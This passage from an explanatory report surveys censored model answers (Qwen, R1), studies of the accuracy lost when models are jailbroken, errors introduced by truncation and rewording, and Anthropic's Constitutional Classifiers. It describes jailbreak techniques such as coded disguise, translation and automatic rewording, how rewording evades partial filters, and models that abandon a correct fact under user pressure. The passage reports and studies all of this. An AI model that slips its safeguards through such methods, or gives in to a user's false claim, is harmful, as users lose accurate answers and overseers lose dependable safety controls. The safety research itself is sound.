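More recent work shows how much the apparent strength of filtering depends on the measure. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested how much medical text a filtered model needs to train on before it can predict such text as well as an unfiltered one. A model with about 1 billion parameters needed only 0.10 million tokens, about the length of a novel. When the researchers also interrupted the original training at intervals to make medical text less probable, the model needed 2.09 million. Both figures are far below the 300 million tokens in the earlier study, but that study used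 larger models and tested answers to questions. A model may learn to predict medical text long before it can answer medical questions correctly.

The quick recovery also limits what other experiments can prove. If researchers train a silent model on documents about Tiananmen and it soon starts to write about the massacre, it may have learned the subject from those documents. Recovery is good evidence of earlier knowledge only if the training leaves the subject out, as the honesty training for Qwen did.

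Chinese models could also have real gaps in their knowledge. *Censorship Chokepoints* (2025) describes research by Yang and Roberts on word representations learned from Baidu Baike, an online encyclopedia that serves as an alternative to the blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia. The paper reports that these representations showed less association with democracy, freedom, government monitoring and historical events. A model trained mainly on such text could repeat the official account even if no later training suppressed other accounts. For the Qwen models, gaps in knowledge can explain only a small part of what they leave out. With the best method for each model, only 6 or 7 percent of the reference facts were missing from all ten answers.

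### What it means for a model to know a fact

Researchers cannot read a list of facts from a model's parameters, so they have to infer what it knows from its behaviour. Casademunt and colleagues reason that if Qwen sometimes answers correctly, it has the knowledge. One correct answer is weak evidence, though, because a model that picks at random among four plausible answers each time has a 94 percent chance of getting the right one at least once in ten attempts.

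The pooled score is stricter, because true statements have to outnumber contradictions. The kind of fact the model states also matters. A model is unlikely to produce the name of a particular statue by luck, but it could correctly guess that a government restricted a religious group, because that is true of many governments.

A model can reasonably be said to know a fact if, under some conditions, it can state the fact without a source in its input and more often than guessing would explain. By this standard, the Qwen models and R1 knew most of the reference facts. Cywiński and colleagues instead tested whether the model applies the fact in other tasks. A model could pass one test and fail the other, as the models with a secret word did when they gave good hints but would not say it.

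Neither test establishes what a model believes. Its training text probably contains both the Chinese government's account of an event and the accounts of foreign historians, and the model can learn to continue either. On this view, elicitation only makes the foreign account more likely and does not uncover a hidden belief. The self-judgement results are evidence against this view, because the models marked their own official-sounding answers as false. But asking a model to check an answer for accuracy may also make text from critical sources more likely.

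Someone who only wants the facts can ignore this dispute, but it matters for whether Qwen's false answers count as lies. A speaker who lies must believe something other than what they say, and so far the experiments have shown only that Qwen can also write different answers, not that it believes them.

### Another model as the reference

The Qwen results also depend on reference facts taken from GPT-4.1 mini's answers, which could contain errors. An error repeated in at least three of its 20 answers would become a reference fact unless Gemini's check caught it. Gemini probably learned from much of the same text as GPT-4.1 mini, so it may share some of the errors. Gemini also judged the final answers, so any bias it had could affect the results at both stages.

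The list leaves out true facts that GPT-4.1 mini did not mention, so the fact counts give Qwen no credit for anything it may have learned from Chinese sources that GPT-4.1 mini rarely or never states. For the same reason, GPT-4.1 mini's own score of 94 out of 100 mainly measures its agreement with itself. On disputed points, such as the number of deaths in 1989, a high score means agreement with an American model, which may be wrong.

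The main finding holds despite these objections. Errors in the list affect the scores with and without elicitation, and they can't explain why Qwen's answers moved so far towards the reference without it being given any facts. The exact percentages are less reliable. R1's 92 percent, for instance, is the share of GPT-4.1 mini's facts that R1 stated, and the rest of what R1 wrote could be less accurate. Historians or archives could provide a better reference, at least for well-documented events.

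## Measurements of accuracy after a restriction is passed

The tests of Qwen compared its answers with another model's, so they could not show how many were true. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking a model questions with known correct answers, first normally and then through a jailbreak, and counting the correct answers each time.

Most jailbreak research has measured how often a model answers. But an answer can still be wrong, and errors on dangerous subjects are hard to detect. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons. Judging whether a bomb design would work takes expertise that few testers have, and a language model used as a judge may lack it too. Even an expert could not tell how much the jailbreak had reduced accuracy without seeing what the same model would write with no restrictions.

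### When any answer counted as a success

Many early studies counted an answer as a success if it contained no typical refusal phrases. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce one such result, a reported 43 percent success rate against GPT-4 for a method that only translated the questions. The answers they got were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

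Five hired raters scored 1,361 answers to forbidden requests on a scale from 0 to 1. Scoring the answers by searching for refusal phrases gave results that were on average 0.48 higher than the raters' scores. This method also tended to rank the 17 jailbreaks in the wrong order, placing those the raters found least effective near the top.

Souly and colleagues replaced the phrase search with a language model that judges whether an answer is a refusal and how specific and convincing it is. A refusal scores 0, and any other answer gets the average of its specificity and convincingness marks. These scores were within about 0.01 of the raters' on average. But a specific, convincing answer can still be false, and an answer with an invented but plausible figure may score higher than one that expresses uncertainty.

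Measured success rates still depend heavily on the scoring method. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight jailbreaks on three small open-weight models with 50 requests. Translation succeeded in 96 percent of cases by the phrase search and in 2.7 percent when a Qwen3 model judged the answers by Souly and colleagues' criteria. For automatic rewording, the rates were 88 and 23 percent. Much of the gap for translation arose because one model simply translated the request back into English in 31 of 50 cases.

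The low figures may be wrong. Nguyen and colleagues did not check the Qwen3 judge against human ratings, and a third scoring method, a trained classifier, gave a success rate of 63 percent for translation.

Errors by a judge can also make equally vulnerable models appear different. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of two systems that each give a forbidden answer half the time, and a judge that classifies 80 percent of each system's answers correctly. If the judge mostly errs by flagging harmless answers from the first system and missing harmful answers from the second, the measured success rates can be 60 percent for the first and 46 percent for the second.

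A method's measured success also depends on the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a published comparison in which one method had a single attempt per request and another had 392. With that many attempts, even a method that rarely works can look effective.

### Harmless questions that a model refuses

Nikolić and colleagues avoided the need for a judge by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, 1,000 grade-school word problems, and competition mathematics problems at several levels of difficulty.

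The researchers produced the refusals in three ways. The simplest was a system prompt that told the model not to answer questions on the subject, and another was to train some models to refuse such questions. Under these two methods, Llama 3.1 70B (70 billion parameters) refused more than 95 percent of the grade-school problems.

For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers relied on the model's existing safety training. GPT-4o rewrote the word problems to involve bombs or drugs while keeping the arithmetic the same, and Claude refused 93 percent of the rewritten problems. An unusual setting could make a problem harder by itself, so the researchers also used harmless versions about unicorns and magic potions. They kept a problem only if Claude solved its harmless version.

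They then applied eight jailbreaks and calculated what they call the jailbreak tax, the share of normal accuracy that is lost:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy through the jailbreak) / normal accuracy

If accuracy falls from 80 to 60 percent, the loss is 20 percentage points, and the tax is 20/80, or 25 percent.

Nikolić and colleagues calculate accuracy through the jailbreak only from the questions that the model answered. The tax therefore leaves out refusals, which can make a user's overall result much worse. Suppose the jailbreak in this example gets answers to half the questions. The user then has correct answers to 30 percent of all questions, wrong answers to 20 percent and refusals for the rest. The user can easily recognise the refusals, but the wrong answers may look just like the correct ones.

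The calculation can also understate the loss, because normal accuracy is measured on all the questions and accuracy through the jailbreak only on those the model answers. If the model mainly answers the easy ones, its accuracy through the jailbreak will look good. This matters most for methods that seldom work, such as one that got answers to fewer than 20 percent of the biosecurity questions.

#### Large losses, but only with some jailbreaks

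The jailbreak that reduced accuracy the most used a second language model to rewrite the question repeatedly until the first model answered. On the grade-school problems, it cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B by 91 percent according to the paper's main text, or 92 percent according to its abstract. The model normally solved 93.9 percent of these problems, so it must have solved only about 8 percent of those it answered through the jailbreak.

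Other jailbreaks, including further training to undo the refusals and an added instruction to answer, reduced the same model's accuracy little or not at all. The refusal methods had therefore not damaged the model's ability to solve the problems, and the large losses seen with some jailbreaks came from those jailbreaks.

How often a jailbreak got an answer did not predict how accurate the answers were. The methods that used a second model to rewrite the question got answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku more than 99 percent of the time. Accuracy on this test fell by up to 26 percent, depending on the jailbreak.

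The wrong answers can be detailed. In one problem, two workers receive their pay in cargo, and the correct answer is that one of them earns 20 kilograms more after 20 shipments. A model solved the harmless version but refused a version about drug trafficking. When a jailbreak got it to answer the refused version, it explained its calculation step by step but applied some of the pay raises to the wrong shipments and arrived at 7 kilograms. Someone who didn't know the answer would have had to redo the calculation to find the error.

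Harder problems did not consistently increase the jailbreak tax. The most damaging jailbreak removed more than 80 percent of the 70B model's accuracy on the hardest competition problems, and even more on the grade-school problems. Nikolić and colleagues repeated the tests on Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters and found similar losses for most jailbreaks. They concluded that more capable models do not reduce the tax.

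### Smaller losses in stronger models

Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic came to the opposite conclusion in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026). They tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. Most came from people who had attacked deployed safeguards, either for Anthropic's bug bounty programme or as professional testers. Nineteen of the 28 disguised the text with some form of code.

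The test questions were harmless, multiple-choice questions, mainly on biology, from five existing benchmarks. WMDP, which Nikolić and colleagues also used, covers biosecurity and mostly tests recall. VCT covers virology, ProtocolQA covers laboratory protocols, and CloningScenarios covers planning DNA cloning experiments. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions.

For every combination of model, jailbreak and benchmark, the researchers tried ten prompting strategies, such as asking for an explanation before the answer, and kept the best score. They did the same without a jailbreak to measure normal accuracy.

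On average, Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1 percent of its normal accuracy. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7 percent at its maximum thinking setting, which lets the model reason at length before it answers. In percentage points, the average losses were 20.4 for Haiku 4.5 and 7.1 for Opus 4.6. The table shows the average tax on each benchmark, calculated from the accuracies that Zhu and colleagues report.

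| Model | WMDP | ProtocolQA | VCT | CloningScenarios | GPQA Diamond | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 30% | 32% | 31% | 39% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 14% | 18% | 34% | 30% | 27% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 11% | 21% | 27% | 24% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 7% | 6% | 11% | 17% | 18% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 6% | 4% | 12% | 17% | 17% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 2% | 0% | 6% | 25% | 6% | 7.7% |

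CloningScenarios accounts for nearly two-thirds of the last row's mean. Without it, the mean tax for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking would be about 3.5 percent. The extra thinking raised the model's normal accuracy on CloningScenarios from 75.8 to 97.0 percent, but its accuracy through the jailbreaks rose only from 62.7 to 73.2 percent, so the tax increased.

This benchmark is also very small. All the normal scores are multiples of 1/33, so it probably has 33 questions, and each one changes a score by about three percentage points.

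The strongest jailbreak in the set cost Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking only about 2 percent of its accuracy.

#### Why weaker models lose more

Weaker models often failed to work out what the disguised question was. In answers to GPQA Diamond from three of the models, Zhu and colleagues found that success at decoding the question correlated strongly with accuracy (0.79, where 1 is perfect). Opus 4.5 could read several codes that Haiku 4.5 could not. Jailbreaks that left the question in plain language caused little loss of accuracy on every model except Haiku 4.5.

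The tax also tended to be higher on questions that require reasoning. To estimate how much reasoning each benchmark requires, Zhu and colleagues compared the models' normal accuracy with and without reasoning before answering. Reasoning added about 1 point on WMDP, 7 on ProtocolQA and VCT, 17 on CloningScenarios and 25 on GPQA Diamond. Averaged over all the models, the tax was 12.0 percent on WMDP and 21.8 percent on GPQA Diamond.

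Zhu and colleagues suggest that handling the jailbreak takes up capacity that the model needs for reasoning, and that small errors build up from step to step. They did not test this explanation. The question format may also contribute. A model that has decoded only a few key terms may still recognise the right option in a recall question, while a problem with several steps can depend on every detail. Zhu and colleagues call the pattern suggestive because it rests on only five benchmarks, which also differ in subject and length.

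#### A test with longer tasks

In a small test, an AI agent had to complete open-ended biology tasks by searching the web, delegating parts of the work to other agents and writing up a result. The agent used a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by an average of 40 percent, compared with 8 to 15 percent for the same model on the multiple-choice questions. The loss on the agent tasks ranged from 2 to 76 percent, depending on the jailbreak.

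This fits the idea that errors build up over many steps, but Zhu and colleagues treat the result as preliminary. Each condition had only 30 tasks, and the jailbreaks were designed for single questions. The agent often stopped following the coded format partway through. In one case, the researchers think the jailbreak displaced the task instructions, so its low score is weak evidence of the model's ability. An attacker with time to adapt the jailbreaks might lose less accuracy.

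### Why the two studies disagree

The studies disagree about whether stronger models lose less accuracy when jailbroken, but they tested models of very different strength. On the biosecurity questions, the largest Llama model normally scored 82.8 percent, about the same as the 82.2 percent scored by Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the Anthropic study. The loss may stay high until models can handle the jailbreak and the question together, and fall only after that. This would fit both sets of results, though nobody has tested it within one family of models over the whole range of strength.

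The jailbreaks were different too. None of the 28 in the Anthropic study uses a second model to reword the question, the approach that reduced Llama's accuracy most. The Anthropic results therefore don't show that automatic rewording reduces accuracy less in stronger models. Claude 3.5 Haiku's largest loss of accuracy was 26 percent, far below Llama's 91 percent, but the two studies also used different questions and produced refusals in different ways.

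Part of the gap comes from the question format. A model that guesses among four options still gets 25 percent right. Llama 3.1 70B normally scored 79.2 percent on the biosecurity questions, so the tax would have been 68 percent if it had been reduced to guessing. Word problems have no options to guess from, so the tax can approach 100 percent.

Guessing also makes the losses on multiple-choice tests look smaller than they are. Haiku 4.5 fell from 82.2 to 55.1 percent on WMDP, losing 33 percent of its original accuracy. Guessing alone would score 25 percent, and subtracting that from both scores raises the loss to 47 percent. The same correction raises the loss for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking only from 2 to 3 percent, so the difference between the models grows.

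Scoring by the best of ten strategies favours the jailbreaks as well. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a best-of-many score should not be compared directly with a single attempt, because the two measure different things. The effect is smaller here than in their example of 392 attempts, because Zhu and colleagues chose one strategy for a whole benchmark rather than the best answer to each question. Zhu and colleagues also chose the best strategy for normal accuracy, which reduces the effect on the tax.

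Choosing the best prompting strategy for each jailbreak requires an answer key. Zhu and colleagues report that any one fixed strategy would have scored several points lower on most jailbreaks. They argue that an attacker would tune the prompts in the same way. A determined attacker could do so with harmless practice questions, but someone who wants a single fact will probably try one or two wordings and accept the answer.

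Zhu and colleagues divide the number of correct answers by the number of questions in the benchmark, so a refusal counts as an error, while Nikolić and colleagues leave refusals out. If the Claude models refused some of the disguised questions, the Anthropic figures overstate how inaccurate the answers they did give were.

The Anthropic result is more relevant to a company assessing its own model, because it covers stronger models and jailbreaks from experienced attackers. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers of leading models not count on jailbreaks to greatly reduce the quality of dangerous answers when they argue that a model is safe to release. This advice is sound even if the average tax is somewhat higher than 7.7 percent, because an attacker will choose a method that works better than average.

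### From test questions to ordinary use

Most people who reword a question about an election or a massacre do not use jailbreaks like these. Zhu and colleagues found that accuracy fell further when a jailbreak added more text, and ordinary rewording adds little. A strong model would therefore probably lose little accuracy from rewording alone, if the question keeps its meaning. But neither study tested ordinary rewording by hand or asked about politics or history.

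Both studies also used questions with short, definite answers, while many of the questions that users have to reword call for several paragraphs. In a long answer, a model can get the main point right and still invent a name or a date. Multiple-choice tests don't measure such errors because they score only the chosen letter. In half of the Anthropic strategies, the model also received the answer options in plain language after it had reasoned about the disguised question. The options may have helped it recover from a misreading, and a user with an open question has no options to provide.

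The harmless questions are a stand-in for harmful ones. Zhu and colleagues assume that a jailbreak reduces accuracy equally on both, but a model could have learned less about the harmful subject or could give deliberately vague answers about it. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that developers give researchers access to versions of their models without refusal training, so that researchers can also measure normal accuracy on the harmful questions.

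Most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past Anthropic's current filters. The average of 7.7 percent therefore includes many methods that would give a user no answer, and the average for methods that work could be higher or lower.

A low tax also doesn't mean the answers are accurate. Haiku 4.5 normally answered only 48 percent of the VCT virology questions correctly, so it would still have been wrong more than half the time after a jailbreak with no tax. The tax doesn't count falsehoods caused by trained suppression if the model also states them in its normal answers, because they lower both accuracies in the formula.

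#### Models released since

Nobody appears to have published the same measurement for a model newer than Opus 4.6, or for another company's leading models. Tests of later models mostly report how often jailbreaks succeed. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published in August, counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds more than 75 percent of the time in at least one area of misuse. The testers found many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts show how hard it is to get an answer from each model, but they don't measure how accurate the answer would be.

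*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that develops AI tests, reports that jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.1 to 18.7 percent across all the systems. For three recent open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Gemma 4 31B, the share was lower with jailbreaks than without. These models may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused more often, which would mean that the safeguards worked. Or the jailbreaks may have degraded their answers so much that they were useless, which would be a jailbreak tax. The rates alone don't show which explanation is right.

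Zhu and colleagues expect the tax to keep falling as models improve. The averages in their study support this, and they think other companies' models will show the same trend. But the average tax can't fall much further on recall questions, where Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking already lost only about 2 percent. Any large change would have to come from problems that need many steps of reasoning. Results on CloningScenarios show that the tax on such problems can rise for a while if a model's normal accuracy improves faster than its accuracy through a jailbreak.

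## How cut-off and reworded exchanges introduce errors

The jailbreak tax measures a model's mistakes when researchers know which question they asked and read the whole reply. A user who saves only part of a reply, or whose question changes meaning when it is reworded, can end up with a false belief even if the model makes no mistake.

### What a cut-off answer loses

Suppose someone asks how long a goldfish can remember things, and the model writes: "The usual answer is three seconds. Books and films have repeated this for decades. But experiments show that goldfish can remember things for months." If a filter stops the answer after the second sentence, the reader sees only the myth. Both remaining sentences are true, so checking them one by one would not reveal the problem.

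In *Beyond Truncation*, Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues (2026) measured how much content is lost when an answer stops early. They used 24 prompts and three small open-weight models to test a program that ends answers early to save computing time. A separate model then scored how well the remaining text covered each sentence of the full answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the scoring model is imperfect, even the full answers scored slightly below 1.

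| Model | Text removed | Score of full answers | Score of shortened answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.0% | 0.958 | 0.785 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.3% | 0.988 | 0.886 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 29.3% | 0.989 | 0.753 |

The answers lost content almost in proportion to the text removed, so the endings did more than repeat earlier points. Of 17 answers checked more closely, the program had cut eight, seven of them mid-sentence. All 56 sentences it removed contained something new.

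A content filter could do more damage than these figures suggest. The program cut answers off at roughly the same length regardless of subject, but a filter cuts them off at the passage that triggers it, so the reader is especially likely to lose the part about the restricted subject.

Corrections also tend to come late. *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026) describes a system in which a small model writes the first words immediately and a larger one continues. If the opening is wrong, the larger model by default adds a sentence that starts with "Correction:". A reader who saved only the opening would miss the correction. Similarly, when a service lists its sources below the answer, cutting off the end removes the references a reader would need to check the rest.

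A shorter answer may contain fewer false statements. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports that accuracy declined as answers got longer, even when the earlier text was equally correct. A partial answer can therefore be more accurate per sentence than the complete one but still mislead by leaving things out.

Researchers who can repeat a test usually discard incomplete answers. In *Same question, different history* (2026), the model GLM-5.1 at first completed only about 23 percent of its answers, because it often used up the permitted length on reasoning. The researchers considered truncated answers unusable, so they switched off the reasoning and collected the answers again, which raised the share to about 95 percent. Users of a filtered service can't change its settings this way.

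### When the new question differs from the old one

*WeFair* (2026), a study of search on a short-video service, gives a harmless example of a changed question. A user searches for "crepe cake", and their recent history suggests that they want to watch people eat it. Adding "how to make" to the search keeps the subject but returns recipes, which may be excellent. When rewording changes a factual question in this way, the error is hard to notice because the answer can look good and be accurate while answering the wrong question.

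Some changes are subtler. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of translation into another language and back, includes a sentence whose speaker hints that someone misrepresented figures without directly accusing them. The version "I'm not saying he lied; the figures just don't match" scores only 3 out of 5 because it loses the hint.

Small changes can add up when a text is reworded repeatedly. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had two small models translate English texts into another language and back up to 100 times. One news report began with a lorry driver who was fined after his load fell and wrote off a car worth £50,000. After two round trips through Thai, the car was only damaged and was worth "up to £50,000". In the version after ten round trips, a bus was fined $50,000.

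To measure the loss, another model scored each new version from 0 to 1 by the share of its statements that the original supported. The average loss per round trip ranged from 0.004 through French to 0.040 through Thai. These averages can't all apply to the full 100 round trips, since a score that starts at 1 and falls by 0.04 each time would reach 0 after 25. Much of the loss can come early. In chains that mixed several languages and models, the score was below 0.08 by the tenth round.

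Newer and larger models do much better. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97 out of 100 on chains of widely used languages. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) found that models keep negation almost perfectly when translating most languages, which matters because losing a "not" would reverse a question. Chinese appeared to be an exception, but a manual check found that about 90 percent of the apparent failures in translation into English had only replaced a phrase such as "not clear" with "unclear".

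Models are less reliable at preserving how certain a statement is. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. The paraphrases changed the level of certainty in 38 to 64 percent of the scientific sentences and 24 to 38 percent of the medical ones. Most of the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised it in 20 percent of the medical sentences after one paraphrase and in 40 percent after five.

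Explicit instructions to keep the meaning and certainty and add nothing reduced the average rate for scientific paraphrases only from 51 to 40 percent. The exact rates are uncertain because a language model judged the changes, and people who rated a sample agreed only weakly with each other.

Belem and colleagues tested statements, but the same change would matter more in a question. Rewording "Could the minister have resigned because of the scandal?" as "Why did the minister resign because of the scandal?" turns the claim being questioned into an assumption.

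Qualifications also disappear when a model passes on an answer. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, sent a 195-word news article through 100 relays of Gemini 3 Flash, each with an instruction to share the important parts. On average, 8.8 of 26 tracked details survived. Some loss was to be expected, since the task was closer to summarising than to paraphrasing. Place names always survived, but hedged statements, which help readers judge how far to trust the rest, disappeared first, and half were gone after about one relay.

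In a second experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara started with ten versions of a text on artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain. After 100 relays, all ten expressed about the same moderate confidence, so a reader could hardly tell from the wording how certain the original was.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) found that leading models also introduce errors when editing long documents, corrupting an average of 25 percent of the content after 20 rounds. The errors were few but severe, so the loss was uneven, but it is equivalent to a steady loss of about 1.4 percent per round. This rate does not carry over directly to rewording one question, which is an easier task.

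#### Two rewordings and one answer

Suppose a user has a question reworded twice, each rewording keeps the meaning 95 percent of the time, and the model answers 80 percent of questions correctly. If the errors are independent and a question whose meaning has changed always gets a wrong answer, the user gets a correct answer about 72 percent of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.80). With five rewordings, the figure falls to about 62 percent.

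Accuracy also depends on whether the rewordings go wrong on the same questions that the model does. If they go wrong only on questions the model would have answered wrongly anyway, accuracy stays at 80 percent. If they go wrong only on questions it would have answered correctly, with each error on a different question, accuracy falls to 70 percent. The model can also answer a misread question correctly by luck, which would raise the figure slightly.

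Rewording a question can change a model's answer even when the meaning stays the same. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions, using paraphrases they had checked for equivalence. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 points. But for up to 23 percent of the questions, the model answered the original wording correctly and most of the paraphrases incorrectly, or the reverse.

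Correct answers that a model gives confidently are only somewhat more likely to stay correct after rewording. In *The Wording Effect* (2026), models lost 38 percent of their least confident correct answers and 18.5 percent of their most confident ones after a rewording that kept the meaning.

### Leading questions and borrowed text

A question with a false premise assumes something untrue and asks about something else. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes the resulting errors to the associations a model learns between sequences of words. A name or claim in the question makes associated words more likely in the answer, whether or not the answer is true. In one example, a mention of "Lion King" strengthens the association with "Elton John".

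This affects some of the evidence from Chinese services. Qwen was asked why Qin Gang had been dismissed, a question that already stated the dismissal. The answers that acknowledged it are therefore weaker evidence that Qwen knew of it than answers to "What happened to Qin Gang?" would have been. But one answer denied the dismissal, so Qwen did not always accept the premise.

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that models respond to users' factual errors ambiguously and ineffectively. According to *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026), routine task requests make models less likely to correct errors. A model may therefore give fewer warnings about errors in a text when asked to tidy up or extend it than when asked whether it is true.

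A model may also correct an error and then give in. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) includes a conversation about the false claim that swimming right after eating causes dangerous cramps. The model corrected the claim, held its position through three rounds of objections, then endorsed the claim on the fifth turn. Researchers call this tendency to agree with users sycophancy. Training on people's rankings of answers may contribute to it if raters prefer answers that agree with them.

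A single conversation can't show how often models give in, and the rate depends on what counts as giving in. *SPINE* (2026), which tests models with 100 false-premise questions and repeated pressure, counts a reply as giving in only if the model unconditionally asserts the false premise as its own view. It separately records whether the correct fact still appears. A vague reply would not count, though it could easily leave a user more confident in the mistake.

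Someone with a partial answer may give it to another model and ask for the rest. The second model then has to produce text that fits the fragment, including any errors in it. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), researchers inserted errors into a chain of reasoning and had models continue it. All the models sometimes noticed the error, but all except DeepSeek-R1 lost a meaningful amount of accuracy.

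Errors also tend to follow errors in a model's own text. In *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026), a claim was more likely to be unsupported if the claim before it was unsupported. The ratio rose from 1.28 for the smallest model to 2.85 for the largest. This is partly because a model that knows little about a subject makes many unsupported claims about it. In answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, the ratio was lower but still above 1, at 1.08 to 1.71.

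Even an accurate continuation is a new answer by another model, and it shows nothing about what the filter removed from the first answer.

### Choosing among attempts

People who reword a question several times usually keep the attempt that looks like an answer. Suppose a model refuses 70 percent of the time, answers correctly 10 percent of the time, and gives a convincing false answer 20 percent of the time. A user who tries until the model answers will get a false answer two times out of three, even though only one attempt in five produces one, because the user discards the refusals.

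Choosing among answers can also introduce bias. A user who suspects a cover-up may reject a dull, accurate answer and keep rewording until a more dramatic one appears. If the user then shares only that answer, readers can't know how many others contradicted it.

More attempts make it more likely that at least one is right. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, compared five attempts in different wordings with five in the same wording. Different wordings raised the share of questions with at least one correct answer by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points, but lowered the share with all five correct by 0.5 to 11.3 points. For example, if a model answers a question correctly in 60 percent of wordings, the chance of at least one correct answer in five attempts is 99 percent, and the chance that all five are correct is 8 percent.

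The 99 percent chance that at least one of the five answers is correct helps only a user who can recognise the correct one. Someone who picks an answer at random is still right 60 percent of the time. A user could reasonably take the most common answer instead, but this did little to improve accuracy in *Same Question, Different Answers*. On a set of hard factual questions, GPT-4o got 19.8 percent right with the original wording and 16.3 percent by majority vote across the wordings.

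Taking a majority vote among answers can't supply a fact the model never learned. A model asked for a name or date is likely to give one, so a rewording that gets past a refusal may produce an invented detail, especially if it doesn't allow "I don't know" as an answer.

Repeating a question can expose some made-up answers. If ten attempts give six different dates for the same meeting, the model is probably guessing. Ten identical dates are harder to interpret, because the model may have learned the date or may produce the same plausible guess each time.

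### Why two models may agree and both be wrong

Asking a second model would be a good check if the two models made unrelated mistakes. Suppose each model answers 80 percent of four-option questions correctly, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. When they agree, they are right 98 percent of the time.

Different models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, but the vote did not show which one.

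If the second model in the example fails on exactly the same questions as the first and picks the same wrong option 87 percent of the time, the two are right in only 82 percent of the cases where they agree, barely better than one model alone. Real pairs of models probably fall between these extremes.

Using models from different companies does not reliably solve this problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, versus a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models were especially likely to share errors, so picking the two best models does not make the check independent. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got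 wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

Shared training data is a likely reason. Developers collect much of the same text from the web, so a mistake that many sites repeat can end up in many models. Some developers also train models on the output of others, as DeepSeek did with the small versions of R1. Two models may have learned about a censored event from the same few articles, and two models with web search may open the same page.

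Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement. If two models give different dates for the same event, at least one is wrong, and the user knows what to check.

An independent check needs evidence from a different source than the claim. For a political event, that could be a court record, a dated photograph of known origin or a report by a journalist who was there. Two newspapers that reprint the same agency report count as one source. A chatbot's links are a good start, but the user has to open them, because the model's summary might have left out a "may" or a "reportedly".

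It also helps to check each claim against the source separately, because an answer about a protest may give the right city and year but an invented number of arrests. Rereading the original question can show whether the rewording changed what was being asked. A second model can still suggest where to look, preferably without seeing the first answer, since it may simply agree with it.

Sometimes no independent source is available, particularly where a government has closed its archives and punished witnesses. Agreement among ten models on the number of deaths does not replace such a source, because all ten may be repeating one early estimate.

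## Tests of stronger filters and what they cost

Rewording works when a filter detects only some versions of a forbidden request, and users get a partial answer when the filter acts too late. Developers have responded by training filters on many more wordings, checking the question and the answer together, and tracking a user's messages over time.

The best-documented filters of this kind are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most measurements come from Anthropic, and there are few independent results.

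### Filters trained on a written policy

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a plain-language policy listing what the filter should block and allow. For chemical weapons, the forbidden topics include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted topics include high-school chemistry. A language model without refusal training wrote requests covering both lists, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers then had these examples translated, paraphrased and disguised with known jailbreaks, so the filter learned from many versions of the same request, all with the same label.

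Examples from the permitted list improved the filter's robustness by more than 40 percent, probably because they helped it distinguish harmless messages from violations. A filter that distinguishes them poorly needs a higher threshold to avoid blocking harmless messages, so it misses more violations.

The system combines an input filter with an output filter. After every token, the output filter estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful and stops the stream once the estimate passes a threshold.

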